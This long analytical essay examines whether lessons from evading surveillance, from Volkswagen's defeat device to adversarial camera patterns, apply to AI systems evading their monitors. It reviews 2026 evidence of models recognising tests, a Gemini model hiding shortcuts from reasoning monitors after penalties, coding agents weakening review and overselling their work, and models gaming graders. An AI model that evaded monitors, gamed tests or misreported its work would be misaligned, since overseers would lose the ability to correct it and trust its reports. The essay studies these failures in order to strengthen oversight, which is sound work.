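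They found several obstacles to hiding a vehicle from surveillance cameras. The person hiding it can't choose the camera's height or angle. At realistic surveillance distances, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which is too big for anything that moves. Video also gives the detector many chances to spot the vehicle. Even if an attack succeeded in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. Like the calculation for road signs, this assumes that failures are independent, which may not hold because neighbouring video frames look very much alike.

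Anyone who wants to hide something also has simpler options. In a separate test on software that identifies speakers by their voices, a sophisticated attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while the most effective of three crude ways to degrade the recording reduced it to 32%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects were less dangerous to the military than the academic literature implied. They reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some researchers had reported only their best examples.

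Their two main findings are compatible because they measure different things. The classifier processed one still picture at a time, and the attacker controlled the whole picture. In the desert, the attacker controlled only a printed object, which a moving camera recorded repeatedly. The team knew everything about the models there, so lack of knowledge wasn't the obstacle. The attacks on the four cars had to work on an unfamiliar model and in repeated images taken from changing distances, so their low success rate is not surprising.

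*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a more recent aerial study, reported even weaker results outdoors, with no successes in its physical test. It gives an upper limit for the success rate instead of calling it zero, and treats repeated views of one parked vehicle as related. It also subtracts the failures that an ordinary design of the same size would cause, so that the attack isn't credited with failures that come from simply covering part of the vehicle.

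### Do more sensors help?

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras with other sensors, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera would not fool radar. They did not test this by attacking a combined system, and their main evidence is a fatal crash that did not involve an attack.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. By the time it classified her correctly, the remaining record was too short for it to predict that it needed to brake. Two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would not have helped.

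Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensors need to feed a lasting record of the car's surroundings, even while an object's label is uncertain. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. Wang and colleagues found a similar kind of memory in three of their four cars. However, a car that stores every object it detects will also store fake ones.

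The RAND team wrote in 2022 that attacks were limited to one type of sensor at a time. That is no longer true. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that hid people from several detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a heat-sensing one. Five volunteers took part, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from every angle. The detectors were research models, and an attacker might find a camera and a radar much harder to fool together than two cameras. Still, adding a second sensor is less of a safeguard if the same change to an object can affect both. (Combining independent measures is a broader principle, which a later section discusses.)

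### How quickly can the defender respond?

Once defenders know about an attack, they can often retrain the model to resist it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with simulated radar images. A disturbance added to the images lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 on a standard scale of 0 to 100. After the team retrained the detector on disturbed images, it scored 56.

They compare this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the faster side gained an advantage. They estimate that a software fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install, and that training staff takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical warnings. An attack that hides something is especially hard to notice, because nothing happens when it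 succeeds.

Retraining also protects mainly against the examples the defender has collected. An attacker can reuse the method behind an attack pattern on the updated model. Zhang and colleagues think an attack is good for only one use once it has been discovered, which may be right for a particular pattern but is too optimistic for the method. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several published defences for person detectors, though only two people wore it in the physical test.

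### Faces, people and number plates

Tests of attacks on cars that read road signs can show how well an attack carries over from a familiar model to an unfamiliar product, and how much the rest of the product affects the outcome. Both questions also arise when cameras watch people. However, reading road signs is not surveillance, because the car is observing a sign, which can't adapt, rather than the person who tampered with it. These tests therefore can't show how people adapt to cameras or what deters them.

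For face recognition, the evidence on real products is patchy. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep faces from being recognised, calls transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge. It also describes physical tests that got past four commercial services meant to detect fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports an attack developed on research models that also worked on a commercial face-recognition camera, without knowledge of the camera's software. It adds that researchers rarely test such closed products.

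Experiments on face recognition can be very small. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested ten people indoors and showed that the attack transferred between two research models, but its effect on commercial systems remains an open question. Ten people are enough to show that an attack can work, but not how often it would work on thousands of different faces in bad light.

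Attacks on person detectors now cope much better with changes of viewing angle, one of the practical obstacles in RAND's desert test. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports clothing that evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, indoors and out, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper does not name any commercial product among its targets. Its success rate is also per image, so it does not show how well the clothing would work against a system that tracks people through a video. If a camera got ten independent looks at the wearer, a 90% success rate per look would mean about a 35% chance of evading detection in all ten.

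The most direct recent test of deployed surveillance comes from outside academia. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher who designs patterns for clothing and cars to confuse vision systems, covered a Toyota in one (TechSpot, *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*, 2026). He tested it on roadside cameras made by Flock, an American company, which record passing vehicles and their number plates. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported that the cameras could not tell that the Toyota was a car. Tsui's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) more cautiously says that the patterns can hinder "some" surveillance algorithms.

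This is a demonstration by one person on one car, without the repeated runs and comparison objects of a proper study. It also matters a great deal which part of the system failed, because a camera that doesn't recognise the shape of a car might still read its number plate, which is what police usually search for. A follow-up, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), says hiding is possible "if you turn your car into a blindfold", which suggests serious drawbacks for the driver. A police officer can also spot a car covered in a strange pattern more easily than an ordinary Toyota.

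## Does the evidence from people and cameras apply to AI systems?

Drivers, air monitors and printed patterns are a long way from a language model that repairs a company's booking software. What researchers have learned from them applies to AI only by analogy. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents that gain from unwatched behaviour, and get feedback about what the monitor notices, tend to find its blind spots.
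2. Capable AI systems may be agents of this kind.
3. The monitors that people use on AI systems have blind spots.
4. As AI improves, the agents gain more from it than the monitors do.

If the first three premises are true, some AI systems will come to evade their monitors, and if the fourth is also true, the evasion will get worse with time.

### How strong is the tendency?

Many agents never evade surveillance, even when they would gain from it. Marx thinks people accept surveillance more often than they resist it, and security cameras reduced crime even where offenders could have moved out of view. So the first premise is false as a claim about most agents in most places. It holds up better for agents that can easily find and use a blind spot, as Tesla's drivers could. A coal power station would have had to cut its output for a day to use one.

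An AI system may be in the drivers' position during training. The drivers learned fast because they had a lot of practice, quick feedback, stable rules and minor penalties, and training can provide all four. A model may attempt similar tasks thousands of times while a grading program scores each attempt by the same rules, and a bad score leads only to a small adjustment.

A model loses much of this opportunity to learn evasion once a company deploys it. Its weights usually stay fixed from one job to the next, and nobody has to tell it whether the monitor flagged anything. It can still learn within a long job if the monitor blocks some of its actions, and its developers may train a new version on records of what the old one did. Even so, an AI system is most likely to learn evasive behaviour during training.

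### The organisms that played dead

Volkswagen's engineers wrote its software to recognise an emissions test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, list similar products, including smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks. They note that in most past cases the impulse to deceive came from people. Can a machine come to evade a monitor when nobody wants it to?

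The evidence can apply to AI systems, as the computer scientist Charles Ofria discovered by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes his discovery. Ofria worked with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, or mutations. The programs that copy themselves fastest leave the most offspring. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that in Avida, a research system Ofria helped create in 1993, organisms get extra processing time for doing simple calculations, which lets them copy themselves faster.

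Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, and mutations that made them copy faster would have confused the results. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while but then started to climb, which the deletions should have prevented.

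The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. They looked dead in the test but copied faster than their ancestors everywhere else. The test deleted any mutant that copied faster everywhere but spared those that copied faster only outside it, so the descendants of the spared mutants took over without any organism planning it.

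Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs that organisms met elsewhere. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now sometimes skipped the calculations that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking real copying rates down each family line, instead of relying on a separate test, and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

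Weeding can make weeds resemble the crop over many generations, because the weeds that happen to look like it survive. Kovařík and colleagues use this example, known as Vavilovian mimicry, to argue that behaviour can be strategic in its effects even if no reasoning produced it.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The collection is good evidence that selection can produce evasion, but a poor guide to how often it does.

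### Selection without intent

Developers rarely breed language models as Ofria bred organisms, but training also selects for certain behaviour. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training rewards both, and the second is often easier to produce.

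In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object, which satisfied the people judging it. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of such cases, points out that the system had no explicit awareness that a human was evaluating it.

The usual objection is that AI systems don't want anything, so they have no reason to evade a monitor. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares AI systems with human insiders, people who misuse the access an organisation has given them. It argues that language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense, and that what looks like scheming may be only a statistical response to an ambiguous prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language,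 where it was also easy to read human abilities into ambiguous behaviour. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that the risks from scheming may never materialise if AI agents have no motivation.

This is a good reason to doubt stories about what a model secretly wants, but a weaker reason to expect no evasion, since Ofria's organisms had no motives and still evaded. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by defining oversight evasion by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

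Intent affects how well evasion carries over to new monitors. A habit selected by training fits the monitor used in training and may fail against a different one. Ofria's organisms could fool one test environment, but changing its inputs was enough to hinder them. A system that reasons about its situation could also adapt to a monitor it has never encountered. Replacing the monitor after training is therefore a much better defence against trained habits than against deliberate evasion.

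A second survey, *AI Deception* (2025), goes further and states that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. The evidence from people doesn't support that, since many capable people have good opportunities to cheat and don't take them. The second premise is only that AI systems *may* be agents that evade monitors, which seems safe to assume.

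### Can a monitor that records everything have blind spots?

Shop cameras can miss an aisle, but a company can record every word an AI agent writes and every command it runs. When the agent works on the company's own computers, coverage can be nearly complete.

However, a monitor can record an action without recognising what is wrong with it. The vision models in the previous section received every pixel of the altered road signs and still misread them. Similarly, a monitor may read an entire program and overlook a security flaw, or mistake a deliberate flaw for an accidental one. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can be only as good as the evaluator's ability to recognise harm. Running the evaluation for longer doesn't help if the evaluator can't recognise the harm when it occurs.

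Using AI models as monitors adds another weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, and that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. If a company uses the same model as agent and monitor, the monitor may miss the mistakes that the agent is likely to make.

Organisations can have blind spots too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds that American government programmes for detecting insiders date from when every insider was human, and that some official definitions cover only "personnel". A security team may therefore have logs of an AI agent's work but nobody assigned to read them. Of the four premises, the hardest to dispute is that monitors of AI have blind spots.

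### Does greater capability favour the agent?

The fourth premise is much less certain. Some support for it is that developers who don't trust their most capable model may want a weaker, more trusted one to watch it, and the stronger model may then do things the weaker one can't follow. Casper and Mindermann describe research on using less capable systems to oversee more capable ones, partly by giving the overseer more computing power or having strong systems debate each other. They caution that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned.

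Monitors improve too, as the models they are built from improve. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and a monitor can look back over a whole job, while the agent has to act without being able to predict which parts will attract attention.

Testing has the same uncertainty. Better AI should help developers write more realistic tests, but it should also help models tell a test from reality. Kovařík and colleagues think that making a convincing test could become easy, prohibitively difficult or something in between, depending on which ability grows faster. Nobody has measured these abilities well enough to know which will.

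The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because even a monitor that keeps pace with the agent has blind spots the agent can learn. The fourth premise matters mainly for how long today's evidence about a monitor will stay valid.

### What an overseer can do with AI but not with people

A developer can give a model the same task a thousand times, with no memory of earlier runs, which an employer can't do with a cashier. Martin and Mercer note that language models can be tested endlessly and that automated tests run very quickly. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 500, a single run probably won't show the misbehavior, but 1,000 independent runs have an 86% chance of showing it at least once.

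Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show when such repetition works. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if the tests reveal no insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. The table shows what happens if the assistant is misaligned and the company spots every insecure program in the tests.

| The misaligned assistant | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs after release |
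|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever happens | 0.004% | About 100 |
| Chooses its own rate but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | About 10 |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | Up to 10,000 |

The middle row assumes the assistant gains nothing from writing secure code, so its best rate is about one insecure program in a thousand. At a much higher rate it would almost certainly fail the tests, and at a much lower rate it would gain little after release. More tests barely change its chance of passing, but they reduce the number of insecure programs it writes after release. With 100 tests instead of 1,000, the company should expect about 100 insecure programs if the assistant passes. Ofria's random inputs may have helped so little because each mutant faced only one test.

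Realistic tests may still not be enough. If real use often contains a clue that could never appear in a test, the assistant loses little by behaving well until it sees one, and in this model no number of tests will catch it. Overseers would have to look for giveaways in real use as well as in their tests. Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models, and a real company would miss some of the insecure code.

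Overseers also control the machines that AI systems run on. Casper and Mindermann describe tools built into hardware that could certify which program is running, where, and how much computing power it uses. These tools could help detect a copy of an AI system running where it shouldn't be, though they wouldn't show what an authorised copy was doing.

Control over training is even more powerful, because developers can choose what a model learns from and retrain it when they find a fault. But Casper and Mindermann, like Bengio and colleagues, warn that a monitor becomes less reliable when developers use its scores to train the system it watches. Ofria's test environment had a similar problem.

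### What makes an AI agent harder to watch

An AI agent can do in minutes what takes a person days, so a human reviewer may see a harmful action only after it has taken effect. The volume of actions makes this worse. Suppose the copies of one agent take a million actions a day, and one in 10,000 is a violation. If a monitor catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it would miss one violation a day, and reviewers would have to find the other 99 among about 1,000 false alarms.

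Copies of a model share weights, so they also share habits. People have to tell one another about a blind spot, but a habit that gets one copy past a monitor will tend to get the others past it too. Shared weights can also help the overseer. An employer who catches one cashier stealing learns little about the other cashiers, but a developer who catches one copy misbehaving has reason to suspect all of them and can retrain or withdraw them together.

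Models may know a lot about how people monitor them. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI insider's training data may have included every known insider case in history. Kovařík and colleagues say that the most useful tests leave the largest traces in public data, so a model may recognise a well-known benchmark from descriptions of it. Developers can keep some tests private, but they also want their models to know about the world. General knowledge of monitoring helps a model less against random checks.

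The comparison with people is weakest on penalties. Under the deterrence condition, an agent with nothing to lose complies only if it is certain to be caught.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds no simple AI equivalent for the incentives, monitoring and enforcement that people use on human agents. Developers could try to give an AI system something to lose, but the paper cites an argument that programming AI agents to care about their own resources would recreate the conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to manage. Retraining a model after a violation may change its future behaviour, but the prospect of retraining deters the model only if it expects to be retrained and wants to avoid it. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might manipulate an AI system, since they can be imprisoned. To control the system itself, an overseer has to rely much more on blocking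 harmful actions and repairing the damage.

### Where the camera attacker misleads

People who attack vision systems seem more comparable to an AI agent, because they too face a machine-learning model. In RAND's test, an attacker who knew nothing about a classifier did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. This could suggest that keeping an AI monitor secret is hardly worth the effort.

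But RAND's uninformed attacker could train a similar model and practise on it freely. A deployed AI agent usually has no copy of its monitor, can't see the monitor's scores, and leaves a record of every failed attempt. Secrecy may therefore protect an AI monitor considerably better than it protected RAND's classifier. The AI case is closer to RAND's when developers train the agent against the monitor, which amounts to practice on the real target, or when they build the agent and monitor from the same model.

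Camera tests are a poor basis for estimating how often AI agents will evade their monitors. The researchers were trying as hard as they could to make a model fail, so their success rates don't measure how often an agent would try to evade monitoring. An agent can also change course halfway through a job, which a pattern printed on a car can't do.

### Four predictions that evidence could refute

If the analogy is sound, the following should be true of AI systems.

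1. Their behaviour differs when they can recognise a test. Volkswagen's cars and Ofria's organisms behaved better under test than elsewhere. Researchers can give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. The prediction fails if models misbehave just as often when they recognise the test as when they don't. The two versions have to be equally difficult, or the comparison will measure that instead.

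2. Pressure on one visible signal separates the signal from the behaviour. Lehman and colleagues relate this to Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, which hold that a measure tends to become corrupted when people are under pressure to improve it. Tesla's drivers learned to nudge the wheel without paying more attention. If developers train a model to satisfy one monitor, that monitor's scores should improve more than the model's behaviour does on a separate measure. The prediction fails if the two improve together. It doesn't require any intent, so confirming it would not show that a model was scheming.

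3. Laboratory rates are a poor guide to rates in use. The error could go either way. Attacks on road signs worked far less often on real cars than on research models, while Volkswagen's laboratory results made its cars look far cleaner than they were. The prediction fails if rates measured in tests regularly come close to those in real use. Confirming it would be weak evidence of evasion, because ordinary mistakes can produce the same gap. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong lesson, and no monitor was involved.

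4. Independent measures reveal what a single monitor misses. A satellite exposed the gap around the air monitors, and road tests exposed Volkswagen. For AI, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations, can catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. A second monitor will also raise false alarms, so researchers need cases where they already know the answer. One of the paper's evaluations uses eight models with hidden habits, seven of them from the UK AI Security Institute. One of the seven answers mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. The prediction fails if monitors of different kinds keep missing the same violations.

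## How have AI systems behaved under monitoring so far?

Most of the evidence on how AI agents behave under monitoring dates from 2026, and much of it from the autumn. A large part comes from the companies that build the models, because outsiders rarely see how agents behave in training or in a company's daily work. The evidence supports some of the four predictions better than others.

### Recognising a test

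Models recognise tests more often than they used to. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In November, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, evaded monitors of its written reasoning more successfully.

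Developers treat evaluation awareness as a problem for their own results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it alongside deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where a model that hid its knowledge could appear harmless. OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment test results. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness as part of the wider question of whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use. The company also monitors models during training and deployment, and stress-tests them with adversarial audits.

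For the first prediction, though, recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared agents' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent encounters something relevant to safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and has to decide how to respond.

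All six models did worse in the tests than outside them. An agent that behaved well just to pass inspection would do better in the tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An agent that meets a warning halfway through a job might decide that the test measures persistence, and carry on. It would then fail because it misread the test, so its failure would be weak evidence of what it would do for a customer.

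Telling the agents only that they were in a test changed nothing, but this may be weaker evidence against the first prediction than it appears. The agents were in a test either way. If many of them had already worked that out, the extra sentence would have had no effect even on a model that behaves differently under test.

A small experiment the following week had a different result for one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour.

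| Model | Took the shortcut, no mention of a test | Took the shortcut, told of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model behaved as predicted. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and used only one task for this comparison, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the two models are closely related and only the newer one reacted strongly, so results from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

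Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts in about 10% of attempts across peralice's whole set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, anyone who judged the model by tasks built to tempt it would overestimate its honesty.

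### When Google penalised the reasoning

The second prediction was that pressure on one visible signal would change the signal without changing the behaviour, as it did when Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel without watching the road. The clearest example from AI so far arose by accident.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. The run mistakenly applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model lost points when it wrote about a shortcut.

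The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have seen only the fall and reported a great success.

The 61% includes only shortcuts the model wrote about, so it can't establish that the model took fewer. The figure falls by the same amount whether the model gives up shortcuts or keeps taking them but stops writing about them. Unmentioned shortcuts rose, so at least some of the fall came from the model leaving out shortcuts it still took.

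Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before the penalty had any effect, discussing about 89 and leaving 11 unmentioned. A 61% fall in the discussed shortcuts leaves about 35. If unmentioned shortcuts now make up 36.4% of the total, there are about 20 of them out of about 55.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed in the reasoning | 89 | 35 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 20 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 55 |

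On these assumptions, the real reduction was about 45%, and the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning nearly doubled. This interpretation is also the most favourable to the penalty. If the 11.2% and 36.4% were shares of all the model's attempts rather than of its shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have more than tripled, and the total number of shortcuts would have fallen only if the model had initially discussed a shortcut in more than 41% of its attempts.

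As with Ofria's organisms, none of this requires a plan to hide anything. This was an accident, not a designed experiment, so other changes during the run may also have contributed to the figures.

Researchers had expected something like this. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a similar point in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). It thought that technical and commercial pressures could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but acknowledged that some safety methods that train the reasoning directly might be worth the loss. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

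Ordinary training seems to do much less damage. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models of the time. That fits with Google's experience if the harm comes from scoring the reasoning itself. Training that rewards only results puts less pressure on a model to change the reasoning it writes.

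OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that leading models at the time also had little deliberate control over their written reasoning. OpenAI found that reassuring, because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. Google's accident shows the limits of that reassurance, since training can change what the reasoning reveals even if the model can't deliberately control it.

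### Coding agents in real use

Most tests put a model in an invented situation. Selena Zhang and the Docent team at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, instead analysed records of about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's staff.

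The team measured *monitor evasion*, which it defined as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, and *overselling*, which means making the work look more complete, certain or successful than it is. In Marx's terms, monitor evasion is often closer to breaking a monitor, while overselling is closer to feeding it a false signal.

A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, if the record contained evidence of malicious intent, or if the consequences were serious, such as damage that would be hard to reverse.

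| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A person would need months to read that many sessions, so a language model judged them. Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions from an informal description of each behaviour, scoring guides for unrelated behaviours, and sessions that people had annotated. The draft included a definition, a procedure for deciding and worked examples. The team then reviewed it and rewrote parts by hand. For each session, the judge recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe. The team took particular care to keep harmless sessions out of the severe category.

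The 1.9% is about 95 sessions. If Transluce's own sessions had the same rate, about 70 of them should have contained a severe case, but the judge flagged at most one, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The two sets of sessions differ in several ways that could explain their different results. The users may have given their agents different kinds of work, used different models, and supervised them more or less closely. People who study misbehaving agents probably write clearer instructions and step in sooner. The definition of a violation also depends on permission, so skipping a review counts as one only if the team doesn't allow it. Projects with few checks also give agents few chances to weaken them. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of it.

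The near-zero rate in Transluce's own sessions suggests that the judge doesn't often mistake ordinary work for severe misbehaviour. If it did, it should have flagged dozens of those sessions. It could still have missed cases in both sets, because it reads the record of a session and can't count evasion that left no recognisable trace there.

The judge found severe cases in only around 2% of sessions, but coding agents now do so much work that a low rate can still produce many cases. At the public rate, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a week would have about 190 severe cases of weakened review in that time, though the results from Transluce's own staff suggest that another company might have almost none.

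### Do tests predict real use?

Hsu and Arnesen's study of six models supports the third prediction, that laboratory rates are a poor guide to rates in use. The two rates differed because the tests made the models look worse than they were, not because the models were hiding anything. A developer who relied on the tests might have spent months fixing a problem that customers rarely had. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two rates directly.

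Another OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), counts against the prediction. Before a new model's release, the company's researchers replayed earlier conversations using the new model, forecast from its replies how often it would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with its behavior after release.

Rates that change a lot from one model to the next are the hardest to forecast. When the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons. It was also more accurate than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. These are few comparisons, but they come from actual forecasts.

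The simulation probably worked because it looked like real use. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the replayed conversations as in real ones, but far more often in traditional tests. The rate in real use isn't zero because models sometimes mistake a real request for a test. West Virginia University's road trips exposed Volkswagen for a similar reason, since they looked like ordinary driving.

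However, an agent's job is harder to replay than a conversation. An agent reads files, runs programs and visits websites, and a realistic copy has to reproduce them all as they were at the time. So the forecasts are good evidence that tests of chatbots can come close to real use, but weaker evidence about the agents that most need monitoring.

### Has anyone checked the monitors?

Google's training accident comes closest to a test of the fourth prediction, that independent measures reveal what a single monitor misses. To count the shortcuts that the model's reasoning left out, Google needed other evidence of what the model had done. The reasoning alone suggested a 61% improvement, but the other evidence showed that much of the remaining problem no longer appeared in the reasoning. This evidence comes from one training run, however, rather than from a monitor in routine use.

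The useful figure for a monitor in service would be the share of violations that it misses but a second, different check finds. OpenAI looks for such misses, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers what its monitors have been finding in internal traffic and how it audits that traffic. An audit by the same company isn't independent in the way that Zou's satellite was. No outside body appears to have published a comparison between a monitor and a second check, so the fourth prediction is untested for AI systems in everyday use.

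Outsiders have sometimes discovered misbehaviour by a company's agents on their own. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how independent researchers recently discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. The case shows that the public may learn of serious misbehaviour months late. OpenAI's monitors may still have caught the attack, because a company can know about an incident without announcing it.

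A more systematic check has only just begun. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company.

Transluce's part started in early December and lasts six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read the written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as many records from earlier training and test runs. They will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, which checks the tests more than the monitors.

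The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and has barred publication of results about internal-only models. But Transluce accepts no payment, keeps editorial control, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

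### Monitors that work and models that leave them alone

An AI system could also attack the monitoring itself, which would be much worse than taking shortcuts. Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring, and Dragan and Popa report that it did not.

That is better evidence than an absence of incidents would be, because Google gave the model an opportunity and a reason to turn on its monitors. It counts against any claim that capable models generally do so when they get the chance. As with every test of this kind, though, the model might have behaved well because it recognised the temptation as a test. Google also reports that, in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading, so a model that leaves its monitors alone can still look for an easy way to a good score.

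Monitors also catch a good deal by reading a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* compared leading models and judged most of them "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. Giving a weak monitor more computing power for each judgement also helped it do better against a strong agent. This suggests that if agents outgrow the weaker models that watch them, developers can make up for part of the difference by letting the monitor work for longer. It is unclear how far that can go as the difference grows.

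Developers and public bodies now use monitoring as part of their response to incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Because the reports cover only cases that somebody noticed, they can't show what share went unnoticed.

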